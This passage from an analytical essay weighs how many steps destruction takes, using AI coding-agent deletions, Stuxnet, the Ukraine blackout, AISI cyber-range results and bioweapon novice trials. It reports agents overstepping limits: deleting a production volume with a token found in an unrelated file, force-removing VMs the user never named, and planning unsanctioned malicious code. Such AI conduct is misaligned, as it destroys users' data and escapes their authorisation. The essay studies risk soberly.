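2. It looked for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, without checking what else used it.

The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for a reason, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model composes this kind of explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Crane calls the answer a confession because it also lists safety rules the agent had broken. The rule it quoted against destructive actions mentions only Git, a program that keeps past versions of files, and doesn't clearly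 cover a request to delete cloud storage.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command and on where the agent got the token, but disagree on why the token was so powerful. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

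Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted with it, and that the newest remaining backup was three months old. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps emergency copies at another site, and that it recovered all the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. Before then, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent a day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

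The data may have been recoverable because the command deleted a whole volume. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer had deleted data from inside a live database and asked for the same help. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot in case a customer deletes a whole volume. If that is right, deleting the volume was easier to undo than deleting data inside the database, even though it was more drastic.

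### The 48,218 files

The next case rests almost entirely on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the case on 25 September 2026. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

The developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-option data, and to test the repairs on a copy, called the mirror, without touching the working files. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last job was to rebuild the mirror. An existing script could not refresh it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

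The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. The agent's script treated the junctions as part of the mirror and deleted the files they led to. It ran for 103 seconds and, according to its log, deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The agent then told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

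The script also damaged the folder where Git kept the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents were gone, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable.

### Home directories

Several agents have deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds nearly all of a person's own files. In December 2025 Claude Code ran this command on a developer's Mac:

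`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders. The last, two characters long, stands for the home directory. Claude itself made the diagnosis when the user showed it the log (Willison, 2025). According to Docker, which sells tools for isolating programs, the losses included family photos, years of project files and the Mac's store of passwords, without which Claude Code could no longer connect to Anthropic.

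In July 2026, users reported similar losses with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who had looked into a handful of reports. Most often, the agent had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The users had typically given the agent full access, without automatic review or a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can touch).

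eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three complaints with different causes. Joey Kudish said that a second agent had received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from the home directory. Kudish recovered from backups. The investor Matt Shumer reported losing almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database after the agent ran tests that clear the tables.

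A month later a developer wrote that Claude had tested a sandbox by trying to delete the home directory from inside it, and that the sandbox had failed. In the post, which Campbell (2026) shared, the developer blames Anthropic's model Fable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, apparently about the same event, attributes the mistake to Opus 4.8, because an automatic safety measure had switched models partway through. Even someone who watches a deletion happen may therefore be wrong about which model did it.

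### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. As *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claim, unnamed sources said that the production company had given an agent access to the server holding the edited episodes, and that many hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, had planned to show the season from 22 November but postponed it to 2027.

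TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but denied that AI was to blame. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed the loss on human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, objected that her comments did not rule out AI involvement. But five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, wrote that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement.

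TV4 isn't neutral, but the only evidence that an AI agent deleted the season is anonymous, so this case shouldn't count as an accident by an AI agent. If TV4 is right, a person deleted the season as easily as an agent could have. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the whole season again.

### How many steps the losses took

The table counts decisions and conditions, not commands or deleted files.

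| Loss | The agent's decisions, from its first mistake | Earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 3: delete a volume; use a token from an unrelated file; skip the check | 5: a token with full powers; a file the agent could read; no delay before deletion; ordinary backups that vanished with the volume; no human approval |
| 48,218 files | 2: write a script that follows junctions; run it | 4: links from the mirror to the working files; an older script that could not refresh the mirror; no limit on where the new script could delete; no current copy elsewhere |
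| Home directories (GPT-5.6) | 2: try to redirect `$HOME`; delete `$HOME` | 3: full access; no sandbox; no automatic review |

The agents needed two or three decisions, or five to eight steps counting from the first condition. No agent seems to have intended to destroy anything, so none of the decisions had to be right for that purpose, but some had to work technically. The PocketOS agent needed a valid token, the right address and a correctly written request that named an existing volume. A much weaker agent would probably have received an error message or stopped at the mismatched credential.

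In two of these cases, the trouble began when the agent worked around an obstacle. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, called a system card, describes another such case. A user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find them under the names the user gave, so it picked three others without asking and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone.

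Working around obstacles also lets an agent finish long tasks. The agents in these cases were useful as well as dangerous, which fits badly with the argument that the agents to fear are those too unreliable for useful work. Crane was paying for what was then Anthropic's flagship model, and the agent that deleted 48,218 files had just completed ten repairs.

Abdelwahab suggests that people handle their mistakes better than agents do, because a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on. The evidence for this is mixed, since the agent that wrote the deletion script reported the damage itself, and Knight Capital's engineers increased their losses while trying to fix the problem.

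Having an agent ask for permission doesn't always prevent accidental deletions. An engineer at the software company Mergify describes agreeing to an agent's offer to clean up "all worktrees" (working copies of a project) without asking which ones it meant. The agent deleted 29, along with unsaved work.

Whether a loss was permanent depended mainly on whether a copy survived. PocketOS and Grigorev both recovered their data from copies they could not see. For the same reason, the number of deleted files is a poor guide to the damage. Spikelab describes how small automatic scripts, each working as designed, recorded the deletion of 875 files in Git. The owner could restore the files because Git still had the previous version of the project.

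Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours. At the time of the incident, the delay applied to deletions made through its website but not to those made by the method the agent used. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would probably have reduced the loss to a short interruption.

### Why a list of accidents gives no rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but even a perfectly accurate list could not tell us how often agents cause accidents. Suppose a list contains *k* accidents, victims report a fraction *f* of all accidents, and agents have completed *N* sessions. The accident rate per session is

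q = k / (f × N)

A list supplies only *k*, the number of reported accidents, so the same list is compatible with very different accident rates. If victims had reported every accident, 188 reports would mean one accident in about 53,000 sessions with 10 million sessions, or one in 5.3 million with a billion. If victims had reported only one accident in a thousand, the rate over a billion sessions would be one in 5,300.

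The fraction *f* is hard to estimate. People have more reason to post about losing years of photographs than about restoring a folder from a backup in five minutes. Lists can also include accidents that agents did not cause. A careful compiler relying on the first reports from Sweden would have made this mistake. A list may also grow only because more people are using agents.

People who compile incident databases often depend on the same news reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes what an agent "reportedly" did in the PocketOS deletion. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, describes the model as deleting files "autonomously". This is true but leaves out the confusion over `$HOME` that OpenAI found in most of the cases.

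A record without accidents is also less reassuring than it looks. If an agent has completed *N* independent sessions without an accident, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is about

q = 3 / N

A developer who has seen a thousand sessions without an accident can rule out only accident rates above about one in 330. A company would need about 300,000 sessions in a row without an accident to show that accidents happen in fewer than one session in 100,000.

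### Measured rates

AI developers can produce better evidence than lists of incidents because they can also count the runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI tests whether its models preserve a user's changes and avoid accidental destructive actions. GPT-5.6 did worse on this test than its predecessor, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT-5.6*. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks, but described the absolute rates as low.

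OpenAI estimated those rates by simulating the model's behaviour on programming work from inside the company. On its severity scale for bad behaviour, level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the rate of such actions as 0.019% for GPT-5.6 (about one in 5,300) and 0.003% for GPT-5.5 (about one in 33,000). The rate of unwanted deletions must be lower, because level 3 also includes disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, as the security company NeuralTrust notes. Vaughan nevertheless treats the figures as rates of destructive behaviour.

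The sixfold increase is also less certain than it appears. OpenAI earlier reported a rate of 0.01% for GPT-5.5, according to eido-askayo (2026), which is three times the later figure for the same model. Different samples of work or chance could explain the gap. At a rate of 0.003%, even 100,000 runs would contain only three cases on average.

A rate this low can still matter to a large organisation. If 0.019% were the rate per session, a developer running 20 sessions every working day would see a severity-3 action about once a year. A company with a thousand such developers would have about four a day.

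The share of actions that are irreversible differs from the accident rate, because users want most irreversible actions. At Anthropic's figure of 0.8% of tool calls, a session of 100 calls would average 0.8 irreversible actions. If these were spread independently, about 55% of such sessions would contain at least one. To get an accident rate, we would also need the chance that an irreversible action is a mistake. If that were one in 10,000 (chosen only for illustration), about one session in 12,500 would include an irreversible mistake.

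### How far the damage reached

Each of these agents damaged only what it could access, which was one company's database or one person's computer. The PocketOS deletion had the widest effects because other businesses relied on the company's records. Very few actions caused serious losses for the people affected, which is good evidence that an agent can do considerable local harm by accident.

These accidental deletions are much weaker evidence about large-scale harm. If 188 agents damage 188 separate systems, the victims can repair them separately, and no one else is affected. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers because a single release reached all of them. An agent that controlled a similar update system might cause damage on that scale with no more actions than the PocketOS agent took, but someone would first have to give it that control, and none of these agents had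 anything like it.

The accidents also make deliberate destruction look easier than it is. The PocketOS agent was already working on a computer that contained the token, whereas an outside attacker would have had to break in and find it. The agent's request also left Railway's emergency copies intact, and an attacker who wanted to destroy the data permanently would have had to find a way to delete those too.

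## Sabotage of networks and industrial plants

An AI agent can delete a database by accident, but people who set out to damage machinery through its computers have needed long plans, at least in the two best-known cases. The United States and Israel damaged Iran's centrifuges with Stuxnet, and attackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in December 2015.

### Stuxnet

Iran enriched uranium at a plant near Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin extremely fast. The attackers wanted to break some of them without the plant's staff realising that anyone was responsible. Divided into broad stages, they had to:

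1. learn how the plant arranged and controlled its centrifuges
2. write a program that could interfere with the controls, and test it, reportedly on centrifuges of the same type
3. get the program onto a control network that had no internet connection
4. make it act only on the equipment they wanted to damage
5. strain the centrifuges gradually, so that the failures looked like ordinary breakdowns
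6. hide the changes from the operators for as long as the damage went on

Each stage took many steps. Traces of the work go back to about 2005, and most of the known damage came about four years later. The program spread much further than its makers intended, and security researchers found it in 2010.

*A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, reports that the attack damaged nearly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, or about 11%. Iran could still enrich uranium. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, concludes that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

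Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, explains why the attackers achieved so little despite so much work. Breaking into a computer system is fairly cheap, but causing a particular physical effect also requires knowledge of the machinery. Engineers pass on much of that knowledge in person and never write it down, so intruders can't copy it from a computer, and the attackers needed spies as well as programmers.

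The attackers also had a very narrow target. Israel had proposed bombing Natanz, which would not have required understanding the centrifuges' controls. Stages 4 to 6 were needed only because the attackers wanted to damage certain machines and keep it secret. Similarly, the bridge demolition crew needs a long plan because it has to leave the neighbouring houses standing.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a technical analysis of Stuxnet, argues that attacks on physical equipment don't require a state's resources, and warns of copycats. This is compatible with the many steps Stuxnet took if copycats have less demanding goals. A saboteur who would accept any visible damage at any plant could skip the steps needed to stay hidden and to find one particular set of machines.

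### What Stuxnet cost each side

Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) estimates that Stuxnet probably cost its makers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. On that estimate, the attackers spent around ten times as much as the defenders. Skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides, and the attackers' main expense was intelligence.

Slayton describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates and did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are. Another cost model gives the opposite result, with the defender spending seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spend. The years of preparation are better evidence than either ratio that this kind of sabotage is hard.

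An expensive attack can still be worthwhile for the attacker. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, a two-month delay would be worth about $1.7 billion, probably more than the attackers spent. This is a rough way to value a delay, but it suggests that the expense of a long chain of steps won't deter an attacker who wants the result badly enough.

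The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied that people also study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, which were not typical either, because understanding them is so important. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but not to estimate the cost of other attacks from it.

Slayton argues more generally that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how skilled each side is and how complex its goals are. Attackers often seem to have the advantage because their goals are simple and defenders manage their systems badly. Attackers who need a precise physical result have a more complex goal and lose much of that advantage.

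### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers switched off electricity at three regional power companies in Ukraine within about half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power. Slayton attributes the blackout to Russia. In broad stages, the attackers:

1. got into the companies' office computers, at least six months earlier
2. explored the networks and collected staff passwords
3. reached the separate systems that controlled the grid
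4. opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, which cut off the supply
5. damaged computers and communications equipment to slow the recovery

Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, so the companies had to operate parts of the grid manually for months.

| Attack | Preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
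|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | about four years | nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges unusable | less than three months' delay to the nuclear programme |
| Ukraine, 2015 | at least six months | about 225,000 customers without electricity | one to six hours for the supply, months for the control systems |

The companies' own operators routinely sent commands to open circuit breakers. Once the attackers controlled the system, they could do the same with very few commands per substation, much like the deletion of Grigorev's database. Nearly all the work went into gaining that control at three companies without alerting any of them, and being ready to act at all three at once.

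The effect was also easy to reverse, because opening a breaker doesn't damage it. The companies still had manual switches that duplicated the computer controls. The attackers evidently expected a quick repair, since they added a stage to delay it, but the blackout still ended the same day.

### Two simulated networks

Past attacks are a poor source for counting steps because, as Slayton points out, successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the effort an intrusion takes. Slayton asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency training exercise how many attempts it took to break in. The organisers did not collect that figure, because participants would have had to stop and record each attempt, and it was unclear what should count as one.

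This is easier with AI agents, because software can record everything they do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built several cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where researchers can test attacks safely. One, "The Last Ones", represents a company's office network. Its builders divided the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimated that a human would need about 20 hours.

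Until 2026 no model had finished it. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as stating that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

That description was soon out of date. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

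AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial plant and has only seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, and the newer version did so in only 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower was not much easier than The Last Ones despite having far fewer steps, which suggests that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

| Range | Steps | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Newer version, May 2026 | Per-step success rate implied by the newer result |
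|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |
| Cooling Tower | 7 | none | 3 of 10 | 84.2% |

The last column assumes that all the steps in a range are equally hard. An agent that got 98.4% of steps right would complete seven of them 89% of the time, nearly three times the newer version's rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only ten attempts. If the model's true success rate on The Last Ones were only 30%, it would still complete seven steps of the same difficulty 77% of the time, and three or fewer successes in ten attempts would occur about 0.2% of the time.

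So the steps in Cooling Tower must be harder on average, or at least one of them must be very hard. After the first test, AISI warned against concluding that industrial systems are difficult for AI, because the model had got stuck on the office-network part of the range. The test therefore didn't show how well the model could attack the industrial part.

The number of steps also depends on how the designers divided the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones. The newer version's 6 successes in 10 attempts imply a success rate of about 94% per milestone, compared with 98.4% per step. Measured in milestones, the same network is only slightly longer than Cooling Tower.

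The April results also suggest that the 32 steps are not equally hard. Three of the ten attempts finished, and the average across all ten was 22 steps, so the seven failed attempts must have completed an average of about 18 steps. If the steps were equally hard and the chance of finishing were 30%, failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average. The early steps seem to have been fairly easy for the model, with the hardest ones coming later, although seven failures are too few to be sure.

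After a wrong move in these ranges, the model could keep trying until it had used up its budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. It started with access to the network, nobody was defending the networks, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off a security alert. The ranges therefore test whether an agent can work through a long chain of steps, but they remove the intruder's dilemma, which is the need to stay unnoticed at every stage.

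The Last Ones also ends before any sabotage, because its final objective is to copy data from a protected database. An intruder with full control of a company's network could probably delete that data too, but would still have to find and destroy the backups to make the loss permanent.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The builders planted a weak path for the models to find in the earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

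AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. At 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 completed runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

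The models received only an objective, which was to take administrative control of the research part of the network, separate from the corporate and management parts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

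The steps in this work can't be counted as they were for The Last Ones, because there was no planned path to divide up. The work was closer to research than to carrying out a known plan, and an agent that can do it can probably do a great deal of useful work too. Such an agent doesn't closely match the one in the original argument, which is dangerous even though it can't finish long tasks.

OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into this network, even though it was capable enough to destroy years of someone's files by accident. Users had blamed it in July for deleting their home directories.

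GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, more than 200 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in.

The two times don't measure the same kind of work, so they are not strong evidence that breaking things is easier. The five months cover building the whole network, while the 15 hours leave out everything OpenAI did to build the model. Taking control of a network is also not the same as destroying it. The cost of each further break-in still matters to defenders, however. Once OpenAI has built the model, its users can run it again for a few hundred dollars, whereas Stuxnet's makers would have had to repeat much of their spying to attack a different plant.

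AISI tested the models under conditions that differed from a real attack in several ways:

- The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were off, unlike in the versions that the public can use.
- The network had automatic security software, but no people or AI systems were responding to alerts.
- AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
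- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router gave the models a foothold that AISI had not intended, so they could skip some of the steps the test's designers expected an intruder to need. A fairer test would correct this, but real networks also contain such mistakes, and Zero Energy had one even after five months of work by security specialists and an outside review.

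Zero Energy was also small, had no real users and ran entirely on its own computers, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. These differences didn't necessarily make the test easier. Real employees choose weak passwords and click on malicious links, as two Binance engineers found, and old networks contain forgotten machines that nobody has updated. An intruder might therefore get into a real company more easily but have more trouble understanding its network.

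Even with these reservations, the models improved quickly. In April the best model completed a planted path through a weakly defended network three times in ten. By December two models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The NCSC responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

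In February, AISI found that the time horizon for its shorter cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested next exceeded that trend. Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackout are good evidence that deliberate destruction can take many steps, but needing many steps no longer reliably stops the strongest agents.

### Obstacles other than length

A long chain of steps can still protect a network if a defender is watching the network. Suppose an agent gets all 32 steps of The Last Ones right, but a defender has a chance *d* of stopping it at each step. The agent finishes 52% of the time if *d* is 2%, 19% if *d* is 5%, and 3% if *d* is 10%. As agents make fewer mistakes, long attacks are increasingly hard to finish because they give defenders more chances to catch the agent. Zero Energy gives no estimate of *d*, because nobody was there to respond.

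Barriers inside a network can also stop an agent that has already entered it. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model took over a deliberately exposed machine, extracted passwords from it, and then tried repeatedly to reach other machines but failed. The network used microsegmentation, which divides it into many small zones and restricts movement between them. The account comes from Zero Networks, which has a commercial interest in microsegmentation, and the test covers only one design. But it suggests that a single well-placed barrier can be harder to pass than many ordinary steps, much as Cooling Tower's seven steps were harder than the 32 in The Last Ones.

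People can also be barriers. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which an agent's unsanctioned plan to get malicious code into a public software project failed because the project's maintainer refused to approve the code.

Industrial plants may be less protected against sabotage than Stuxnet's history suggests. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the models met every objective in all eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They had not seen the systems before, and they changed their approach when blocked.

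These tests make it doubtful that unfamiliar industrial equipment will delay a strong agent for long. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent could repeat Stuxnet, because there are many more ways to move a piece of equipment than to wear out a thousand particular centrifuges while the operators see nothing wrong. Slayton's point about unwritten knowledge also still applies, because a faster agent can't read what the engineers never put on a computer. It could try to learn some of it by experimenting on the live plant, but each experiment would give the operators another chance to notice.

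## Attempts to build weapons for mass killing

In the early 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that wanted to hasten the end of the world, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside any government. It had only its own members and money, whereas Stuxnet's makers had the resources of two states and wanted to break machines. The cult's history is a good test of whether a barely competent terrorist could kill on a vast scale.

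### Aum Shinrikyo

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the research, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises its findings on the biological programme.

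The cult grew out of a yoga studio that its leader, Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and about two dozen properties, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Judging by their training, at least, these people were much more than barely competent.

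Asahara ordered the first biological weapon after the cult's humiliating defeat in the parliamentary election of 1990. Over the next three years the cult worked on two biological agents and carried out repeated attacks. As far as anyone knows, the attacks harmed nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

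The chemical programme did kill people. In March 1995, about five years after the election, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) gives the toll as 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries, far smaller than the apocalypse Asahara wanted. The toll may understate the danger, since Danzig's team concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

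Bleek thinks that the biological programme probably failed at its first stage and would probably have failed at several later ones. This affects how much outside help would have changed the result. Suppose a programme has four stages and a 20% chance of getting through each, so that it succeeds 0.16% of the time. An adviser who solved the first stage would raise that to only 0.8%, while one who increased the chance at every stage to 60% would raise it to 13%. So an AI system that is moderately useful throughout a project could be more dangerous than one that removes a single well-known obstacle.

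Some of the cult's difficulties came from how it was organised. About a dozen leaders did the key work themselves, which kept it secret but meant they couldn't use other members' skills. Asahara, who controlled the cult, gave money and power to people with poor judgement. The length of the programme also gave the police many chances to intervene. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume the biological work until 1992. Later, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

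Bleek blames the failures on the cult's bungling as much as on the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group might be less inept. Danzig's team also saw the failures as a warning, because the cult kept trying after each one and eventually killed people. These are good reasons not to conclude too much from one very strange organisation. We also can't estimate a success rate, because Bleek knows of only one other non-government attempt to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

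Predictions of imminent catastrophe nevertheless have a poor record. According to a University of Maryland review, several senior American figures expected after Aum that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) cites a US commission's 2008 warning of an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. No terrorist group carried out a biological attack with mass casualties in either period. Perhaps few groups tried, but if the task took only a few easy steps, even a few determined groups should have been enough for an attack to succeed.

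### Tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a central reason weapons programmes fail is a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that written instructions do not convey. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the records of state and terrorist programmes. She found that the work was slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieved what its sponsors expected, however much they spent. The work depends heavily on specialised experience because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them.

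Experience in a related field may not be enough. Aum's chief biologist had trained with viruses and lacked practice with bacteria. Danzig said at the launch of the 2011 study that such work requires "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

This makes the real chain longer than the written one. A recipe may give a single instruction to knead the dough until it is smooth, but the baker has to judge the texture, decide whether to add flour and know when to stop. Suppose a written procedure has 20 steps, each requiring five such unwritten judgements, and a beginner gets each judgement right 97% of the time. The beginner's chance of getting all 100 judgements right is about 5%, compared with the 54% someone would calculate by applying the 97% to only the 20 written steps.

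Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to run a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months, but that diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

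They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so ordinary laboratory skills are common. Most of those graduates, though, had teachers, working equipment and colleagues who could spot their errors. Whether basic skills are enough for a mass killing is much harder to check, because the details that would settle the question would also help an attacker. Aum's experience suggests they are not enough, but the cult made so many poor decisions that this is weak evidence.

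Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier. In an interview summarized by George Mason University (2024), she argues that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. Her argument is reasonable for tools that specialists had to learn to operate, but it applies less well to a chatbot that a novice can question in ordinary language, so experiments are needed to resolve the disagreement.

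### Trials with laboratory novices

On written tests, AI had become very strong by 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) notes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which 57 novices answered biology questions about four times as accurately with AI. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

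Results from a real laboratory were much less impressive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. They had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

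Three of the five tasks formed the core of the sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that success required all three because a person who fails at any one of them can't make a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
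| Forecast for all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The forecasters, who were biologists and people with a record of accurate predictions, overestimated how well novices would do both with and without AI. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the two groups' rates did not differ significantly. So few novices could measure small amounts of liquid accurately enough that, on the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the requirement for moving on to other tasks.

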